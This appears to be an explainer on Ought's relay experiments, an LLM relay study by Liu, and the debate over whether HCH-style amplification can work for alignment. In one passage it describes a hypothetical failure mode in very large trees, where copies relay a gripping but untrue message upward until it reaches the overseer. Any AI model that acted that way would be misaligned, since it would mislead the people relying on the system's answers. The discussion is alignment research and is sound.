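In a separate account, Anthropic describes building whole applications by letting a model choose how to divide the work. In an early version, one agent turned a specification into a list of tasks, and another built one feature at a time, with a structured handover between sessions. Starting each session afresh helped because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developer dropped the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, the developer also stopped dividing the work into features, and the agent built a music-production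 program in one stretch of over two hours. A planning agent still wrote the specification, and another agent tested the result. Anthropic based these choices on performance and cost, whereas amplification uses short pieces partly because people can inspect them.

### A relay of language models

The closest counterpart to Ought's game is an experiment by Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. Eight agents played in a chain, each playing one round and leaving the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything. Nobody divided the games into sub-tasks, so each agent in the chain continued from where the last one stopped, as in Ought's relay.

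All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four. For two of the weaker models, it had got about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to three. Agents that received a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always did well, so the notes were long enough in principle.

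Liu then varied what the agents could see. These are the average scores out of five for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, in the last four rounds of the ten games where the chain did worst.

| Who plays | What they know about earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent each round | A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A new agent each round | A note based on the full record | 3.47 |
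| A new agent each round | The full record | 4.29 |
| The same agent throughout | Everything | 4.24 |

Changing the worker did not reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules can only be found by comparing several rounds, and an agent that has not yet seen the pattern cannot identify which observations to pass on. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. Asking the agents to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help.

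This suggests that tidy notes would not have made every relay chain succeed. A player who cut ten pages to one would have saved the next player time, but might also have deleted an observation whose importance wasn't yet clear. Models can avoid much of this trade-off because they can read a long record much faster than a person with ten minutes. Even with the short notes, Liu found that the chains' average scores were still rising in the eighth round, so additional workers were helping.

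## What the relay says about HCH

In a 2022 post, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, cited the relay as evidence that splitting up problems is a dead end for alignment. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would expect it to fail. He based most of his case on ordinary working life and used the relay as confirmation. He described the post as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. The argument from the relay goes as follows.

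1. Amplification requires people to split hard tasks into short pieces of work.
2. The relay was a fair test of whether people can do this.
3. The relay mostly failed.
4. Therefore HCH is unlikely to work.

### Whether the pieces have to be short

Wentworth had made the first point a year earlier, in the comments on researcher Ajeya Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. He wrote that nobody in HCH thinks for long, although one person and everyone below them may think for a long time in total. The thinking therefore has to be split into small pieces.

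The time limit comes from the need for training data, and it could be longer than ten minutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky took a day as the limit when he criticised the scheme in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), some months before the first relay game. In the simple model of orientation time, eight minutes of reading make a relay with ten-minute turns five times slower than uninterrupted work. The same reading would take up less than 2 per cent of an eight-hour day.

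Yudkowsky doubted that even a day would be enough. He imagined copies of a worker who starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He did not see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, because no copy would last long enough to learn the mathematics behind it. If the group invented it anyway, he expected the workers to be following steps they did not understand, like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. Their good intentions would then not make the program's goals good. Relay players who spent all ten minutes reading had a mild form of the same problem, because the task needed more understanding than they could gain in one turn.

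Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky seemed to disagree about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then running experiments.

Some tasks clearly do split, such as Cotra's example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer with many copies of themselves could send each one to check a single feature of a single neighbourhood, such as safety or price. Other copies would combine these reports into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Cotra added that, for alignment, the question of how good an AI's proposed action is has to split in this way.

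Wentworth accepted that such tasks exist, and gave production lines as an example. He worried that alignment contains a great many sub-problems, and that a single one could make the approach fail if people cannot split it without missing something crucial. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, set a lower bar, requiring only that a large team of non-expert copies be as capable as an expert. On either view, the first premise is sound as long as "short" can mean a day as well as ten minutes.

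### How closely the relay resembles HCH

A relay is a special case of HCH. Suppose Hugh works on a problem for ten minutes and then asks his machine a single question, which contains the problem and all his notes. The copy who receives it does the same:

```
Hugh works for ten minutes, then asks:
│   "Here are the problem and my notes. What is the answer?"
│
└── Copy 1 works for ten minutes, adds notes, then asks the same
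    │
    └── Copy 2 works for ten minutes and finds the answer,
        which goes back up to Hugh unchanged
```

If a relay made up of copies of Hugh can solve a problem, HCH can solve it too, provided Hugh chooses to work this way. HCH may also solve problems that the relay can't, because it lets Hugh ask several questions and compare the replies. A successful relay would therefore have been good news for HCH, but a failed one leaves open whether branching would have helped. Even a successful relay would not have confirmed factored cognition in Ought's strict sense, since each player can see the whole problem. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the LessWrong write-up of the games, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) accepted that the relay would be less relevant if trees of isolated sub-tasks turned out to be important.

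The table compares the relay as Ought ran it with HCH. The last column shows whether each difference made the job easier or harder for relay players than for people in HCH.

| | Relay | HCH | Relay players' job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Chain | Tree | Easier in some ways, harder in others |
| What each worker sees | The problem and all earlier notes | One question, and replies to any sub-questions | Mostly easier |
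| Workers | Mostly strangers of unequal skill | Copies of one person | Mostly harder |
| Number of workers | At most 41 turns on a problem | Can grow exponentially | Harder |
| Practice | Under three turns each on average | Copies can share a method prepared in advance | Harder |
| Time per worker | Ten minutes | No limit in the definition | Harder |
| Check on the final answer | Project Euler's website | None | Easier |
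| Task | Puzzles of 20 to 90 minutes | Any question | Easier |

An early mistake in a chain passes to everyone who comes after, as happened with Step Numbers. In a tree, separate branches can attempt the same question, and if they disagree, something is wrong. But somebody then has to combine the replies, and the relay hardly tested that skill.

Relay players could see the full problem, which let them notice when earlier work made no sense, but reading it took time. Hiding context may occasionally help. Goldhaber and Evans pointed to an experiment in which people passed on what they had learned about using a tool, with limits on what they could tell the next person. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

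Copies of one person would know how good the previous worker was and would recognise the coding style. That removes two of the relay's problems, unequal skill and lack of trust, but each copy would still have to hand over its work to the next. Shah thought it was hard to explain a solution even to a copy of himself who didn't know the answer. In Liu's relay of language models, where every agent in a chain was a copy of the same model, most of the loss still came from the notes. Copies also share blind spots. If one overlooks a faulty line of code, the next forty may well overlook it too, whereas a stranger might catch it.

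Shah put more weight on practice. When one model fills every position, developers can work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas in a human organisation each new person has to learn it. Based on the relay's results, Shah thought, without high confidence, that players could have done significantly better with a method agreed in advance. Wentworth accepted this difference, but answered that if HCH depends on such a method, the proposals should make it central and testing it on people should be a high priority.

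The rows marked "easier" support Wentworth's side. Players could run their code and confirm on the website whether they had finished. They were also working on mathematics, which Wentworth thought was much more promising for splitting up than anything that touches the real world. If people cannot share out a one-hour puzzle with a checkable answer, sharing out a research programme looks harder still. But the rows marked "harder" include the features that HCH's supporters most rely on, all of which the relay lacked. The relay was a reasonable test of what untrained strangers can do in ten minutes. It could have produced strong evidence for HCH, but only weak evidence against it.

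### Wentworth's account of the games

Wentworth described the relay as a complete failure, based on a participant's account. The participant remembered the shared notes as mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, and progress mostly did not accumulate. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this account basically matched the official write-up.

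Some details of Wentworth's account are wrong or doubtful. He thought a turn lasted five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure; it lasted ten. He also recalled Christiano telling him about the "then-upcoming" experiment in the summer of 2019, and asking Christiano what the fallback plan was for when it inevitably failed. But the last relay game took place in November 2018. Wentworth may have misremembered the year, or Christiano may have been talking about Ought's experiments on judging arguments, which ran through 2019, in which case Wentworth's forecast of failure was about a different experiment.

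The write-up also supports only part of the story. The player who commented under it had run into the same unusable ten-page documents, but had made real progress whenever someone left a clear next step. Players also made progress on Prize Strings, Empty Chairs and A Scoop of Blancmange by building on each other's work.

Goldhaber and Evans do not mention any player solving a problem alone, but they do not rule it out. Of the four solved problems, they published a step-by-step record only for Prize Strings, which took three turns. The other three took about 21 turns in total. One of these was Counting Summations, where the task is to count the ways 100 can be written as a sum. A programmer who recognises this standard exercise can write the answer in a few lines, so a player could easily have ignored the notes and finished it alone.

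If that is how the chains solved those three puzzles, the relay's successes are weaker evidence for splitting than they look, because only Prize Strings clearly came from cooperation. It would also mean that the right player could solve the puzzles in one turn, so they never needed splitting. A modest form of the third premise therefore still holds. The relay did poorly, and nobody has separated the reasons, but some chains worked as intended.

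### What Shah predicted beforehand

Shah disputed the suggestion that people hopeful about HCH had failed to foresee the relay's results. As evidence, he quoted a Facebook comment he had written before anyone played the game. The original was probably not public, so readers could not check it.

The comment answered Shlegeris's proposal to use the puzzle about cubes. Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than he would be alone. If he needed five hours, as Shlegeris expected to, the arithmetic was

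5 hours × 50 = 250 person-hours = 1,500 turns of ten minutes.

He suspected that the chain would never finish unless one player was expert enough to solve the puzzle within a turn. He added that this picture was too simple, since players might develop clever strategies, but he expected those to take a long time to appear. A 45-minute problem seemed "much more doable" to him. He thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer and explain the method, and that later players would write the code.

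Much of this fits what happened in the relay. Players struggled to explain things to the next player, and good strategies were slow to emerge. The fifth player who ignores everyone else closely resembles the lone solver in Wentworth's story.

Shah's figure of 50, however, remains untested. It was for a five-hour problem, and Ought's puzzles were supposed to take one person 20 to 90 minutes. All the games together used about 47 hours, less than a fifth of what he thought a single five-hour problem would need. He gave no number for 45-minute problems and said he was quite uncertain about them.

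The cubes puzzle might not have tested the forecast either. Anyone who thinks of sorting the digits of each cube can write the whole program in one turn, so a chain with a few experienced programmers would probably have finished early without splitting up the problem. Shah later commented that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems, and that would be easier to test.

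### Whether a shared goal is enough

Wentworth and his critics argued more broadly about why large organisations work badly and whether HCH would have the same problems. Wei Dai pointed out that people in real organisations have different interests, even when most of them are trying to help, whereas copies of one person would want the same thing. Dai added that people's time is expensive, while HCH can add as many coordinators as needed. Economists' explanations of why firms exist and why markets waste resources depend on people having different interests, Dai noted, and most of the inefficiency in their models would disappear without that assumption. Dai was sceptical of HCH overall but thought Wentworth was too confident.

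Wentworth answered that coordination is hard even among people who agree. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who were not competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the main difficulty was getting information to whoever needs it. People use prices, for example, to decide what to produce, and would find them useful even if everyone had the same goal.

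Another commenter supported this with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents spent hours every week negotiating what each person could do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had trusted each other to be honest all along, but setting a price still saved them a lot of negotiation. Dai replied that detailed, laborious work need not be a problem for HCH, where labour is free.

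The relay bears on the first of Dai's differences. The players were volunteers who all wanted to solve the puzzle, and they had little to gain by misleading each other. They still lost much of their time to reading, and they repeated some of each other's mistakes. A common goal was not enough to make the handovers work, which supports Wentworth's view. The relay has little bearing on the second difference, because players' time was scarce and even the longest chain had only 41 turns.

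Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, explained the difficulty in terms of leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets someone use a component without knowing how it works, and it leaks when the hidden details matter. Byrnes granted that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in his experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task heavily overlap. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see it. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

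The relay included both kinds of work. The function that tests for primes did not leak, but the Step Numbers program did, because workers had to understand the whole program to find its bug. Project Euler puzzles probably leak less than most engineering work, which is a reason to expect worse results elsewhere.

Wentworth also described a danger that arises only in very large trees. Somewhere far down, a copy of Hugh ignores the question and sends back a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, along with a gripping argument. The copy above finds it convincing and passes it on. Even if nobody in the tree had bad intentions, this would happen many times in an exponentially large tree, and the messages that reached the top would be the ones people were most likely to repeat, whether or not they were true.

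A relay could not have revealed this, because the chains were far too short and Project Euler would have rejected a persuasive wrong answer. The Step Numbers bug did pass from player to player, but that was because nobody noticed it. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments, which would give them a way to catch such errors.

### Whether more copies keep helping

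Shah and Wentworth agreed more than their positions suggest when each pictured a group of copies of himself. Shah expected a coalition of Shahs to do much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a method and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he could alone. He expected a group of Wentworths to do fine mainly because they would not use very many copies.

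They disagreed about what happens as the group grows. Shah pointed out that if each copy can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Such a tree has more workers by its ninth level than the relay had turns (281). Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they get bigger, and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah conceded that size is a reason for hope only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before.

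Amplification has the same requirement, and it is not obviously impossible to meet. Drawing on a handful of mostly programming projects, one commenter suggested a "crackpot" rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, ten people produce about 3.2 times as much as one, well above the ten per cent improvement that Christiano and colleagues thought would be useful. But the members of those teams presumably worked for far longer than ten minutes each. The relay does not show whether the rule holds for short turns, because Ought did not measure how much each additional turn contributed.

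### How far the result should shift opinion

A failed experiment counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made failure less likely. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds:

odds after = odds before × P(relay does badly | HCH can work) / P(relay does badly | HCH cannot work).

Shah was hopeful about HCH and expected the relay to struggle. Wentworth thought HCH hopeless and found the relay's failure just what he would have predicted. If both were reasonable, the relay was about as likely to do badly whether or not HCH is workable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of it doing badly was 80 per cent if HCH is workable and 95 per cent if it isn't. Someone who gave HCH a 50 per cent chance before the games should then lower that to 46 per cent. Someone who put the first figure at 30 per cent instead of 80 should lower it to 24 per cent.

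With the first pair of figures, a successful relay would have raised the same person's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent, so the experiment was worth running even for someone who expected it to disappoint. Goldhaber said that if groups had found this kind of problem-solving easy, Ought might have gone on to hold team competitions to find the best strategies for working without context. As it turned out, he did not think much could be concluded about the larger question.

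Christiano, too, treated that question as open more than two years after the last game. In the 2021 discussion of Cotra's post, another commenter took the hope to be that a great many people each thinking briefly could match one person thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed this was what he had in mind if all went well, and added, "We don't know if all will go well." He also noted that people tend to assume a person who thinks for a very long time will keep good intentions, and that this assumption does not automatically apply to HCH.
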